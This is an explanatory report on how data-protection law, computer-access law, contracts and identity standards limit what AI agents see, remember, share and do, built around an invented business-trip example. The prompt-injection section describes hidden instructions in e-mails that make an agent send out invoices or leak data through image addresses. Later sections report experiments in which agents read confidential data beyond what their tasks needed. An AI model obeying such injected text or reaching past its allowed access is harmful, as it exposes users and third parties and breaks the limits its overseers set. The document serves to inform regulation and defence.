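# Rules for what AI agents may see, remember, share and do

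## How an AI agent works and which existing rules apply to it

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of steps towards a goal by using software tools. A plain chatbot returns text, but an agent can also search a mailbox, fill in a web form, pay for an order and send the confirmation to a colleague. It usually does this through the accounts of its user, the person it acts for. The company that builds or sells the agent is its provider, and the organisation that puts it to use is its deployer. The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists research summaries, programming, booking meetings and planning travel among current and near-future uses.

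Few laws mention agents by name. The European Union's AI Act regulates "AI systems" and has no legal definition of an agent, as Nannini, Smith and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). They argue that an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, the external actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. Its internal design matters little, since the great majority of agents share one design. An agent that ranks job applicants and one that drafts sales e-mails may run on near-identical software and still fall under very different rules.

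Anyone who sets limits for an agent today therefore starts from older rules: data-protection law, laws against breaking into computers, and contracts, especially websites' terms of service. Software permissions can enforce some of these rules.

An AI agent has no legal personality, so it cannot own property, make a contract in its own name or pay a fine. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of its January 2026 report on agents, takes the position that agents "are not and should not be considered as legal entities", even if a company tries to blame one for an error. An agent's "rights" to a folder or an account, a term borrowed from computing, are permissions that a person or firm holds and exercises through the agent, not legal rights of its own. An employee's agent may not read the payroll file unless the employee may, and even then someone has to decide whether the agent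 should.

### An invented example: booking a trip

Take an invented case. An employee uses an AI agent as an assistant at work. The assistant can reach:

- a mailbox of 12,000 messages from 800 correspondents;
- the employee's calendar;
- a browser logged in to shops;
- a company card.

An event organiser has written to the employee. The assistant must book the trip for at most 900 euros and reply to the organiser.

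The task needs very little of this access. One message contains the invitation, a few calendar entries show which days are free, and one or two websites sell the tickets and the room. The assistant can open everything the 800 correspondents ever wrote to the employee, though most of them have nothing to do with the trip. The card presumably also works for purchases above 900 euros, unless somebody has lowered its limit.

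### The cycle

A language model on its own turns text into more text and retains nothing between requests. An ordinary program wrapped around the model supplies everything else, and the two work in a loop.

1. **Goal.** The user states what they want. The program puts this into a text, together with standing instructions from the provider and deployer and a list of the tools that the model may call.
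2. **Surroundings.** The program adds material from outside, such as an e-mail, a calendar page, a website or a picture of the screen.
3. **Memory.** It adds stored notes from earlier work, for instance that this employee prefers trains to flights.
4. **Choice.** The model produces the next step. Usually this is a tool call, a single request to another program: search the mailbox for the organiser's name, or list trains for Thursday morning.
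5. **Execution.** The surrounding program carries out the call, often with the user's own password or access token.
6. **Result.** The program adds whatever comes back to the text, and the model chooses again. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer, when the program reaches a limit on the number of steps, or when a person stops it.

Booking the trip might take twenty rounds of this. The employee has approved the goal but has probably seen none of the steps. Some agents start without being asked when a trip appears in the calendar.

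An agent's requests to a mailbox, shop or bank arrive under the employee's name, so they are often hard to distinguish from the employee's own. Some agents also operate the screen and cursor directly. Such an agent sees whatever the employee could see and can click whatever the employee could click, including things unrelated to the task.

### Four points at which a rule can apply

The Spanish data-protection agency, the Agencia Española de Protección de Datos (AEPD), has examined this cycle in more detail than most regulators. Its 71-page guide, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), is for organisations that want to use agents on personal data. It explains how agents work and where they are vulnerable, then covers legal duties, threats and possible safeguards. It leaves out household use and the training of language models, and as guidance it interprets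 existing law without adding to it. In *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, written for an association of privacy professionals, Pliauškaitė dates the guide to 18 February and describes the AEPD as the first European data-protection authority to issue such detailed guidance on the subject.

The guide has its own business trip example, in which an agent notices a journey in an employee's diary, checks routes, exchange rates and the weather, and buys the tickets. The AEPD uses it to dispel what it calls "technological fog". An office assistant or an outside travel agency would need the same data and contact the same services, so the basic legal analysis is the same whoever does the booking. The agent might even leave less data behind, because it could query a booking service without generating the browsing data that a person's visit would. The comparison seems right about the legal questions but is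 less helpful for understanding the risks. An agent looking for one invitation can take in hundreds of unrelated messages, or obey an instruction written in white letters on a white page, which a human assistant would not do. The AEPD accepts that such differences need separate analysis and devotes most of the guide to them.

One difference is that agents are less predictable. According to the AEPD, a slightly different input or a delayed reply can change the steps an agent takes, so the same request can produce different steps on different days. Errors also build up as a task grows longer. If an agent gets each step right 98 times in 100, and the errors are independent, it completes twenty steps without a mistake only about two times in three. A rule-maker can hardly list the permitted steps in advance, so it is more practical to attach rules to the kinds of event that occur in almost every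 run.

The four activities are seeing, remembering, sharing and doing. Seeing means fetching a message or a page. Remembering includes both storing something for later and retrieving it for a new task. Doing covers tool calls that change something in the world, such as a purchase, a deletion or a sent e-mail.

Sharing is harder to assign to one step, because it happens throughout the cycle. A hotel search discloses dates and a destination to the hotel site, whether or not a booking follows. The AEPD describes such calls as "de facto partial outputs" and warns that the user may never notice them, since they are not the result the user is waiting for. If the language model runs on the provider's servers, as it often does, every e-mail the program passes to the model leaves the employer's systems before the agent does anything that looks like sending.

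The AEPD divides the cycle a little differently, asking for protection of personal data at the stages of perception, memory, reasoning and action. Sharing falls mostly under action, and reasoning is a separate stage. There is a good argument for separating reasoning, because a model can infer an undisclosed illness from a request for a step-free room and a monthly hospital appointment, and that inference is new personal data. The ICO raises the same concern about agents that infer sensitive facts while pursuing a harmless goal. It is difficult to stop a model from drawing such conclusions, so in practice organisations limit the information an agent receives and control what it may store, send or act on afterwards.

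In October 2026 the agency published a ten-point leaflet for the general public. Europa Press reported it on 27 October under the headline *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026), a warning against permanent authorisations. The AEPD's *Asistentes y agentes de IA* tells users to ask five things before they delegate a task: what the agent can see, what it can remember, what it can do in their name, where it sends their data, and whether it affects anyone else. The first four match the points in the cycle. The fifth concerns other people, whom much of the law exists to protect.

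### Prompt injection

The user's goal, the deployer's instructions, the stored notes and the contents of a stranger's e-mail all reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably distinguish instructions from other text. This weakness in the cycle affects every limit set on the agent. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits it by placing text in material the agent will read, and the agent follows that text as an instruction.

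Suppose one of the 12,000 messages contains a line of white text on a white background telling the assistant to collect recent invoices and send them to an outside address. The employee sees an ordinary newsletter, but the assistant reads the line while searching for the organiser's invitation and may comply. The AEPD guide calls this a "zero-click" attack because nobody has to click on anything. In another variant from the guide, instead of sending a message, the agent loads an image from the attacker's server and appends the stolen data to the image's web address, which the attacker can then read in the server's records. An instruction can also stay in the agent's memory and take effect weeks later. The attacker may also be a legitimate user who types in text designed to get round the employer's policies. The guide calls this direct injection, as opposed to indirect injection, where the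 instructions are hidden in documents.

No complete fix for prompt injection exists. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a body that publishes guidance on software security, described it in June as an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI. The AEPD likewise tells the public in its leaflet that no measure removes the risk entirely, so the best protection is to limit what an agent can do once somebody has deceived it. If a user writes "Never spend more than 900 euros" in the assistant's instructions, the model may follow the attacker's text instead. A 900-euro limit on the card applies whatever the model has read. The AEPD also advises in the leaflet that written limits guide an agent but do not replace permissions and confirmations.

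### What existing law protects

**Data-protection law** protects the people whom data describe. The main law in the European Union is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the United Kingdom has its own version. Personal data are any information about an identified or identifiable living person, so a name in an e-mail header is enough. The law covers almost anything one can do with such data by computer, including reading them. An organisation needs a legal basis, such as consent, for each use. It must also tell people how it uses their data, keep the data accurate and secure, and delete them when it no longer needs them. People can demand to see their data and have errors corrected, and in many situations they can object to the use of their data or insist on deletion. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive categories such as health, and to decisions with serious effects that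 a machine makes alone. These duties fall mainly on the "controller", who decides why and how to use the data, and partly on any "processor" that handles them on the controller's behalf.

Two principles matter most for agents. Purpose limitation means that an organisation may not collect personal data for one stated purpose and then use it for an incompatible one. Data minimisation means that it may use only the personal data that the purpose requires. The AEPD illustrates minimisation with a guest list. Downloading the whole list to check whether an employee has a place at an event means processing every guest's data, while asking the organiser about that one name gives the same answer. The ICO adds that an organisation should not give an agent access to data merely because it might prove useful one day. This conflicts with how people like to set up assistants, and some of the firms and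 experts the ICO consulted argued that wide access to context is what makes an agent perform well.

In the travel example, the law protects the 800 correspondents as well as the employee. On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which leads the supervision of several global technology companies in Europe, addressed the situation of people like these correspondents. According to its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), people who write to somebody with an agent in the mailbox probably do not know that the agent exists, or that it may process what they wrote. The GDPR exempts purely personal and household activity, but a business trip booked from a work mailbox falls outside that exemption.

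**Computer-access law** protects the owner or operator of a computer system. It grew out of efforts to stop hacking and centres on unauthorised access. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or exceed the authorisation they have, and obtain information that way. Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 covers people who try to access programs or data knowing that they have no authority to do so. An EU directive of 2013 requires member states to punish intentional access without right, at least where the intruder gets past a security measure and the case is not minor. These laws apply whether or not the data are personal, so a table of hotel prices has the same protection as a medical file.

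An assistant that tries out passwords to open a colleague's calendar clearly has no authorisation, and neither does the person who told it to. It is harder to judge the ordinary case, where an employee's software uses an account that a shop gave the employee. Courts have begun to answer whether the shop authorised only the employee or also a program acting for the employee. The offences also depend on what a person knew or intended, which is hard to apply when no person chose the particular step.

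**Terms of service** are a contract between a website and its account holder, and they protect those two parties. They may forbid automated use or password sharing. A site that discovers a breach can close the account or, if it has suffered a loss, sue. A breach of contract is not in itself a crime, and the terms do not normally bind people who never accepted them. The AEPD notes that each outside tool an agent uses brings its own terms, privacy policy and cookie rules, and that the agent might accept new ones in the user's name, by mistake or because an attacker prompted it to. The user could then be bound by terms that no one has read.

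| Kind of rule | Whom it protects | What it turns on | In the travel example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-protection law | The person described by the data | Legal basis, purpose and need | The employee, the organiser and the other correspondents |
| Computer-access law | The owner or operator of the system | Authorisation to enter | The employer's mail system and the shops' servers |
| Terms of service and other contracts | The parties to the contract | What they agreed | The account holder and each shop; the card issuer and its customer |

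Permission under one of these headings does not count as permission under another. The AEPD, for example, tells users that authorising an agent to open a mailbox does not let them do whatever they like with other people's information. A single tool call can raise all three questions. Suppose the assistant logs in to a hotel's website and copies the organiser's private telephone number from the invitation into the emergency contact field. The organiser gave out that number for the event, the hotel might not allow automated visitors on its server, and its terms may require the account holder to make bookings personally. The employee's approval of the trip does not settle any of these questions.

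## Establishing who answers for the agent

Every limit on an agent needs a person or firm with a legal duty to keep it. If the travel assistant may read only the organiser's messages, someone must be responsible for setting up the mailbox that way and answer to a regulator or a court if the assistant reads more. The assistant cannot carry that duty because it has no legal personality. Whoever draws up the limits therefore has to decide whether the employer, the provider, the company that runs the language model or the employee is responsible for each one. Otherwise, each of them can blame another when something goes wrong. The AEPD lists shifting all responsibility onto the user or a human supervisor among the threats that come with agents.

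### Controllers and processors

The AEPD regards an agent as one of the "means" a controller may choose, like any other computer system. An organisation that uses an agent therefore remains the controller of whatever the agent does with personal data. To work out everyone else's role, the AEPD suggests first asking which outside bodies would take part if the same job were done without an agent, and in what capacity. The organisation then adds any data flows that exist only because of the agent.

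In the travel example, the employer is the controller because it decides why its staff travel and which assistant they use. The employee acts for the employer and is not normally a separate controller. The other roles depend on where the data go.

| What the agent does | Role of the outside party | In the travel example |
|---|---|---|
| Runs entirely on the organisation's own machines | There is no outside party | The employer hosts the assistant and its language model |
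| Looks up non-personal information without identifying the user | None under data-protection law | A train timetable |
| Sends personal data to an outside model | Processor | A model company receives the organiser's e-mail |
| Fetches personal data from another body | A controller in its own right | The organiser's register of participants |
| Comes as a complete service from another firm | Processor, with its suppliers as sub-processors | The employer subscribes to the assistant |

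It is simplest to establish who answers for an agent when the agent is fully local, but a travel assistant can hardly be fully local. Even if the language model is hosted in-house, so that no model company is involved, the assistant still has to book rooms from an outside seller.

If the assistant sends the organiser's e-mail to an outside model, the model company may use the e-mail only on the employer's instructions. Some companies also want to train their models on such material. The AEPD accepts that such further use can be legitimate, but under the GDPR a processor that uses data for its own purposes counts as a controller for that use. The employer should therefore check the terms for such uses before connecting the mailbox. Even a query without personal data can make the service a processor if the service links the query to the user to save their chat history.

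When the assistant looks up the employee in the organiser's register, the organiser answers for disclosing the entry and the employer for requesting and using it. Data sent the other way need the same analysis. In the AEPD's example, a clinic's agent sends treatment costs to an insurer, and both are controllers. A hotel that keeps guest records for its own purposes would presumably be a controller too. The guide is less clear about hired suppliers. In its English version, billing data from a car-rental agency under contract to the employer also pass between two controllers, but the case is introduced with "however", which suggests a different answer.

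Many employers will buy the whole assistant as a service. The provider is then a processor, like the outside travel agency in the AEPD's comparison. The employer keeps its duties and still has to check the contract, the retention periods and any transfers abroad, and document who receives which data and in what role. Where the effects on people could be serious, the AEPD also wants evidence beyond the paperwork, such as test results and incidents that other controllers have reported.

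### When agents instruct other agents

This method works best when the employer can list the parties in advance. Suppose the assistant passes the hotel search to another firm's agent, which sends guest correspondence to a translation service. Under the GDPR, a processor needs the controller's written authorisation before it brings in another processor, and it must bind that processor by contract to the same data-protection obligations. An agent that chooses services while it works can bring in a firm that nobody has authorised. An employer that builds its own agent can prevent this by fixing the list of services the agent may call, but one that buys an agent depends on the provider to do so.

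According to the law firm Bristows, it can be hard to identify the controller even without sub-processors if an agent makes choices about how to use data. The controller could be the developer who designed the agent or the organisation that gave it the task, and the question gets harder if another agent built it or assigned the task. Bristows says regulators and courts tend to choose the party best able to protect people. That will often be the developer, who can change the product for every customer at once. Regulators and courts could instead treat developers, deployers and intermediaries as joint controllers, an approach they have already used for online advertising, though Bristows remarks that this avoids the question.

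The AEPD and Bristows could thus classify the same provider differently. The classification depends on the facts, whatever the contract calls the provider, and a provider that alone decides what the assistant remembers and whom it contacts looks less like a processor. The employer is likely to be a controller on either view, so it gains little by waiting for the dispute to be resolved. It can record now which of these decisions it makes and which it leaves to the provider.

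The EU's AI Act raises a similar problem because it divides duties between providers and deployers. Osmond and Jego (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap* that this division breaks down when a deployer takes a freely available model, builds an execution loop around it and connects it to a live database. The Act covers this case better than they suggest, because it also treats as a provider anyone who develops an AI system and puts it into service under their own name, even for their own use. An employer that assembles its own agent can therefore be both provider and deployer. It is harder to assign these duties when an agent combines parts from several firms, none of which designed the combination.

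### The position in the United States

American law reaches a similar result by other routes. The law firm Baker McKenzie concludes that the people and companies behind AI agents are generally accountable for them. It relies partly on the law of agency, under which an employer can be liable for what its staff do within the scope of their work. That law distinguishes actual authority, which the employer has given, from apparent authority, which an outsider reasonably infers from the employer's conduct. The analogy is imperfect because agency law presupposes that the agent is a person, but it makes the credentials, instructions and system access that a company gave its software evidence of what the company authorised. Similar questions arise over who is bound by an agent's contract and whether the user or the AI firm is the one entering a website.

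In California, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence that allegedly harmed a plaintiff may not argue in their defence that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added this rule to the state's Civil Code as section 1714.46. The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025 as Chapter 672, and the privacy group EPIC gives its effective date as 1 January 2026.

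The bill was a precaution. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis for the bill's hearing, found no case in which such a defence had succeeded and cited one failed attempt, in Canada. An Air Canada chatbot had told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. When he did, the airline refused and argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether a page or a chatbot supplied it, and ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars in damages and fees.

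The statute does not determine whether the developer, the firm that modified the system or the user is responsible, and the plaintiff must still prove every element of the claim. The industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had objected that courts might exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved. Senate amendments of 2 September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remain available, according to a later analysis, the California Legislature's *AB 316*. Under the final text, a defendant may still contest causation and foreseeability, or show that somebody else was at fault.

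Foreseeability could matter most for agents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) warned that autonomous systems can behave in ways that neither developers nor deployers foresee, and that courts may struggle to apply the usual liability tests to them. Suppose a hidden instruction in an e-mail causes the travel assistant to send a correspondent's medical letter to a stranger, and the correspondent sues the employer in California. The employer cannot argue that the assistant acted on its own, but it can argue that the attacker was at fault or that nobody could have foreseen the disclosure. The second argument looks weak after so many public warnings about prompt injection, but it would be stronger for a new kind of failure.

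### Showing in software who is responsible

A plaintiff or regulator also has to find out who set the agent to work. If the assistant logs in with the employee's password, the hotel's records contain only the employee's name, even if the assistant made the booking. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), criticises the common practice of giving agents a person's credentials. Shared credentials leave gaps in accountability, which are particularly serious for payments and health records, where the parties need proof of a transaction that nobody can later deny.

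NIST recommends that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates it. Companies can already do much of this with existing standards such as SPIFFE, which lets a company issue an agent a cryptographic identity that other programs can check. An ordinary access key is much weaker proof of identity because anyone with a copy can use it. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession requires the sender of an access token to prove that it also holds a separate secret key, so a thief gains little from copying the token alone.

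An identity shows which program is calling, but not for whom. The assistant also needs a credential that records who delegated the task to it. This can be supplied through OAuth 2.0, the protocol that lets people give an app access to their calendar without giving it their password. Its Token Exchange extension has separate fields for the person whose authority is in use and the program using it, so the hotel's records could show "assistant 12 for employee 417". Another extension, Rich Authorization Requests, can describe the task, such as booking one room for two nights, up to a stated price.

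The record also has to stay complete when one agent hands a task to another. If the assistant forwards its own token to a hotel-search agent, the hotel's records won't show the second agent, but if the second agent uses only its own credentials, they won't show the employee. Token Exchange can list earlier actors inside the new token, and a specification called Transaction Tokens is designed to carry the original authorisation along a chain of people and agents. The credentials should also expire, and the access they grant should narrow along the chain.

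Such a record has limits. An assistant that obeys an attacker's hidden text still presents valid credentials, and the chain will correctly show that the employee delegated a hotel booking, but not why the assistant forwarded the invoices. The extra identities are also a burden. The AEPD warns that large numbers of machine accounts are hard to monitor and revoke, and give attackers more targets.

Much of this work is at an early stage. In February 2026 NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper for a possible project on agents in companies. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the proposal leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, although a hotel website most needs to identify these. Galluzzo (2026) reported in November,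 in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, that the concept paper had drawn more than 600 formal responses. Earlier, in March, the OpenID Foundation (2026), a standards body for online identity, answered a separate NIST request for information and described a gap between the detailed answers that users and agents expect from identity systems and what organisations have installed.

NIST has since begun a series of posts. The second, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), appeared on 27 October. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"), still invites comments on the project's scope and on whether a demonstration is the right form for it. The government's own systems are no further along. In August, the official Doug Cossa acknowledged that federal agencies had no unified way to establish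 an agent's identity (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026).

Transaction Tokens and WIMSE, a related effort on the identity of programs, belong to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) and at least seven other organisations are also working on standards for AI. In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, Flanagan (2026) found less direct duplication between the W3C and the IETF than one might expect.

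Consumer services are further behind than companies' internal systems. A shop has little control over how a customer's agent identifies itself and may be unable to tell the agent from the customer. The FIDO Alliance, which develops alternatives to passwords, is working on binding an agent's credentials to a user's identity, but NIST describes that work as in its "early phases". An employer can therefore require a proper delegation record for its own mailbox and calendar today, but it cannot count on a hotel to accept or keep one.

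### Whether regulators blame the machine

Osmond and Jego compared eleven regulatory and policy frameworks with the technical documentation of six AI developers, and concluded that regulators often attribute human deliberation to software. They object, for example, to the ICO's warning about the "purposes of an agentic AI system being too wide". They argue that an agent does not broaden its own purpose, and that if it reads more personal data than it needs, a developer has failed to restrict its access or to isolate it from other systems.

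The ICO's wording does not support much of this charge. Osmond and Jego quote it largely through a law firm's summary, and even there the next risk listed is "a system being given access to personal data beyond what is necessary", which means somebody has to give that access. "Purpose" also has its legal sense here, as in purpose limitation, so a purpose that is too wide is the controller's mistake. The AEPD is more explicit, writing that using an agent "is not a purpose in itself". Although it lists "new purposes" among the possible consequences, it attributes such consequences to the type of system and its configuration.

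NIST warned in an August post that "an agent's opportunistic nature" can drive it to exploit weaknesses or use forgotten credentials, even when its authorisation is strictly limited. The phrase misleadingly suggests criminal intent, but the practical warning is sound. It complicates Osmond and Jego's account of who is at fault, because the developer may have restricted the agent properly while the employer left an old password in a shared file.

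Their argument has two weaknesses. They describe an agent as "strictly bound" by its standing instructions and its tools, but prompt injection works because the instructions do not bind it reliably. Elsewhere in the paper, they call an agent's steps non-deterministic and unforeseeable to its developer. They also rely on access controls for more than those controls can do. The travel assistant needs to read the invitation to book the trip, but the employer could use the same access to have it compile a profile of the organiser, and only a rule about purpose forbids that.

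Osmond and Jego are right that somebody must set an agent's permissions and answer for them. Their claim that regulators' vocabulary stands in the way is more doubtful. California's statute defines artificial intelligence in terms close to those they criticise in the AI Act, as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy", yet it forbids defendants to use that autonomy as an excuse.

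## Limiting what it may see in the user's own accounts and devices

An employer responsible for the travel assistant has to decide what the assistant may read. Data minimisation sets the upper limit, but the law also requires the data to be "adequate" for the purpose. An assistant that cannot see the calendar, for example, may book the wrong day. Giving the assistant too much access is probably the more common mistake, because connecting a whole mailbox often takes one click and connecting part of it takes some work.

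### From a purpose to a permission

The employer can turn this standard into a permission in four steps.

1. State the purpose as a result that somebody could check. "Book travel and a room for this event, for at most 900 euros, and reply to the organiser" is specific enough. "Help with travel" is not.
2. List the data that the purpose needs. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyPeek*, use a strict test: an item belongs on the list only if the agent cannot complete the task correctly without it. Data that would merely confirm an answer or add background stay off the list.
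3. Grant access to those data only. The AEPD calls this applying the "need to know" principle to agents, and expects the organisation to make sure that the restriction actually works.
4. Set an end date. Access for the trip can lapse once the tickets and the reply have gone out. An automatic date is safer than a plan to revoke access later, because nobody has to remember it.

For the trip, the list contains the invitation, the employee's free hours around the event, and the traveller's name and payment details. It should specify fields and dates as well as sources. For example, "free and busy hours, 10 to 14 May" is better than "calendar" because it leaves out the titles of the appointments. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the owner of the work, not the agent, draw up such a list with a privacy reviewer or a specialist in the field.

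The data an agent needs also changes from one step to the next. In an example from the AEPD, an agent that answers e-mail does not need the recipient's name to check the grammar of a reply. It needs the name to send the reply, but at that point it has no reason to analyse the text again.

An organisation can grant access this finely only if it knows what data it holds. The AEPD therefore recommends cataloguing the data and labelling whole items, such as an e-mail, or single fields, such as its recipients. E-mails, minutes and recordings are harder to label because they have no fixed format, so the guide suggests automated labelling and removing unneeded personal data before the agent sees the material. Few mailboxes have access controls as fine as those available for databases. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, describes established database methods that control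 access by row, column or document, some of which check each request against the purpose for which the organisation collected the data.

### Open-ended tasks

"Book this trip" has a clear purpose, but many people want an agent that will "look after my travel" or "deal with my e-mail". The ICO warns about overly broad purposes because such tasks may tempt an organisation to set one that covers every operation the agent might perform. A broad purpose also weakens data minimisation, because the purpose determines what counts as necessary. If the purpose is "managing the employee's working day", almost any of the 12,000 messages could be relevant.

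Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, adds that even an honest organisation will find it harder to say what is necessary when it does not know what the agent will do. It also notes that the ICO did not intend its report as guidance or formal regulatory expectations. The report shows how the regulator is thinking, but an employer that follows it cannot be sure it has complied with the law.

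The ICO recommends specifying a purpose for each stage of processing. For the travel assistant, these could be finding the invitation, choosing dates, booking and replying, each with its own data. The firms and experts the ICO consulted disagreed about how much access an agent should have at the start. Many wanted the user or organisation to choose the data in advance for a specific purpose, and some expected people to allow more access once the system had proved reliable. Others wanted agents to have wide access from the start so that they would perform better.

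Widening an agent's access gradually is easier to reconcile with the law than granting wide access from the start. But a good record proves only that the agent handles data reliably. Its next task may not need more data, so each extension of access still requires its own reason.

A standing instruction such as "look after my travel" can give the assistant no access by itself. The assistant can instead get access to a small set of data for each trip, for a limited time, and ask if it needs more. The ICO mentions such requests as a possible control. They interrupt the employee, who may start approving them without reading them, so it makes sense to keep them for rare or sensitive sources, such as a folder of medical certificates.

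### Four ways of letting an agent see

How much an agent sees also depends on how it gets the data. If the list in the AEPD's guest-list example has 300 names, an agent that downloads it sees all 300, while one that asks the organiser whether the employee is on it learns only about the employee. The AEPD also mentions "zero-knowledge" strategies, which use cryptography to prove a statement, such as "this person is on the list", without revealing the data behind it.

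The same comparison works for the trip. Suppose the inbox shows 50 messages at a time, the organiser's name appears in 60 of the 12,000 messages, and the organiser sent four of those 60 in the past month.

| Form of access | Guest list of 300 | Messages within reach | Messages the agent probably takes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen view with cursor control | All 300, a page at a time | 12,000 | Sender, subject and opening words of at least 50, plus every message it opens |
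| Access to the whole mailbox or list | All 300 | 12,000 | Anything from one to 12,000, depending on the steps the model chooses |
| Search that returns matches | One entry, or a few if guests share a name | 60, or 4 if the search covers only the organiser's recent messages | The same 60 or 4 |
| Question answered yes or no | No entries, only the answer | None | None, only the answer |

A screen view is the least selective kind of access because it cannot withhold individual fields. A calendar on the screen may show "oncology, 10 a.m.", while a field-level query can return only "busy, 10 to 11". The agent also sees notifications and any other open window. An agent can use some older programs only through the screen, and in those cases a separate browser profile with only the necessary site open limits what it sees.

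The figures for a search hold only if someone has fixed the search terms. An agent that may search for anything can reach all 12,000 messages, so software outside the model has to enforce the restriction on sender and dates.

A yes-or-no question keeps the messages away from the model, though somebody has to build a program in the mail system that reads them and answers. Yes-or-no answers are enough for the guest list, but for the trip the assistant would also need the date, place and starting time. Many narrow questions can add up to a detailed picture, so the AEPD advises organisations to check for revealing combinations of queries.

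For a single trip, the employee could also forward the invitation to the assistant. That exposes one message and requires no connection to the mailbox, though the assistant won't notice if the organiser later changes the venue.

### How often agents read more than they need

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, 2025) found that web agents built on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude were prone to using sensitive information that their tasks did not require. This is a reason to limit an agent's access, even though it would be simpler to connect everything and trust the agent to read only what it needs. Two experiments from 2026, neither involving an attacker, looked at the earlier step of deciding what to open.

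Zhang and colleagues ran ten agents on 1,182 invented cases in 16 fields, including healthcare, finance and human resources. Every case could be completed with the minimum data. In one healthcare task, the agent needed two laboratory values. It could request only those two fields from the patient's record, or request all fields and also receive the patient's national identity number and home address.

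All ten agents took in data beyond the minimum, in anywhere from 6.8% of cases for Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, to 52.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. Agents that completed more tasks also tended to read more, with a rank correlation of 0.82. Llama-3.2-3B's share was low partly because it completed only 54% of the tasks. GPT-5.1 completed 86%, about as many as Claude Sonnet 4, but took in excess data in only 20.6% of cases, so an agent can perform well without reading as widely as Claude Sonnet 4 did.

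The standard in this experiment is so strict that a careful employee who opened a second file to confirm a figure would also fail it. Still, an agent that reads excess data can later disclose it. When the researchers followed each task with a question aimed at a sensitive fact, the agents disclosed it in 17% to 58% of cases, although in some of these the researchers had detected no excess reading beforehand.

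*PrivacySkills* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a more explicit choice of where to get information. In one of its 55 invented tasks, an agent booking a ride from an airport needs to know the arrival terminal. It can ask the user, check a public flight-tracking page, or open the user's private travel account, which also contains passport and payment details. All three give the same answer. The researchers tested five models that anyone can download, with 3,300 counted runs per model in each condition, and rotated the order of the options.

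The agents opened the confidential source in 30% of runs on average. Telling them that the task was urgent made no difference, but when the user was unavailable they opened it in 45% of runs, even though the public source was still available. With a user to ask, gpt-oss-120b seemed cautious, opening the confidential source in 10% of runs, largely because it relied on the user alone in 58%. Without one, it opened the confidential source in 42%. An agent that works overnight, or starts by itself when a trip appears in the calendar, is in much the same position.

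Written instructions helped only partly in both experiments. Biéchy and colleagues told the agents to protect privacy and prefer the least intrusive source, which lowered the average from 30.0% to 28.9%. Labels showing each source's intrusiveness lowered it to 22.7%, and the instruction and labels together lowered it to about 15%. Zhang and colleagues gave five agents a privacy instruction, and each still did more than half of its excess reading. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, went from 48.2% to 36.5%.

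Confidentiality notices inside the data were less promising. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, five of the ten agents were noticeably more likely to disclose sensitive facts in cases with such a notice. The researchers compared different cases, so the notices may not be the cause. Either way, an employer that uses labels should attach them to the source, so the agent sees them before opening it.

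These rates come from invented tasks that always made a broader option available, and from small models or commercial ones released in 2025, so they do not predict how often the travel assistant would read too much. But because telling an agent to ignore unneeded data leaves much of the problem unsolved, an employer has good reason to withhold that data.

### Permissions that never expire

The AEPD's leaflet of October 2026 gives members of the public similar advice. Where the service allows it, they should let an agent read, but require their approval before it changes or deletes anything or opens information they consider delicate. They should connect one folder or one calendar instead of the whole account or device. If the service has no narrower setting, they should consider whether the task justifies connecting it at all.

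The leaflet warns users not to let an agent act without asking by choosing "permitir siempre" ("always allow"), unless this is really necessary and they understand how far the permission reaches. For access to data, the AEPD recommends reviewing permissions periodically and whenever the assistant or a connected app gains new functions, and disconnecting whatever is no longer in use. The review after an update is easy to forget, but someone who connected a mailbox to a tool that only summarised messages may find a few months later that the tool can also send them.

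This advice depends on the user's diligence and the settings the provider offers. The AEPD says that accepting every permission out of tiredness does not amount to control. The ICO doubts that the public can maintain such safeguards without help, and places much of the responsibility on suppliers. A default expiry date would help people who never review their settings. It would also produce more renewal requests, so if the period were very short, people could again start accepting them out of tiredness.

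### Correspondents, colleagues and others who never agreed

A user's mailbox, calendar or photo collection contains information about relatives, colleagues, clients and patients who, as the AEPD puts it in the leaflet, have not decided to deal with the AI. The AEPD advises users to consider who else appears in a source before connecting it, and not to use an agent to collect or infer sensitive details about those people.

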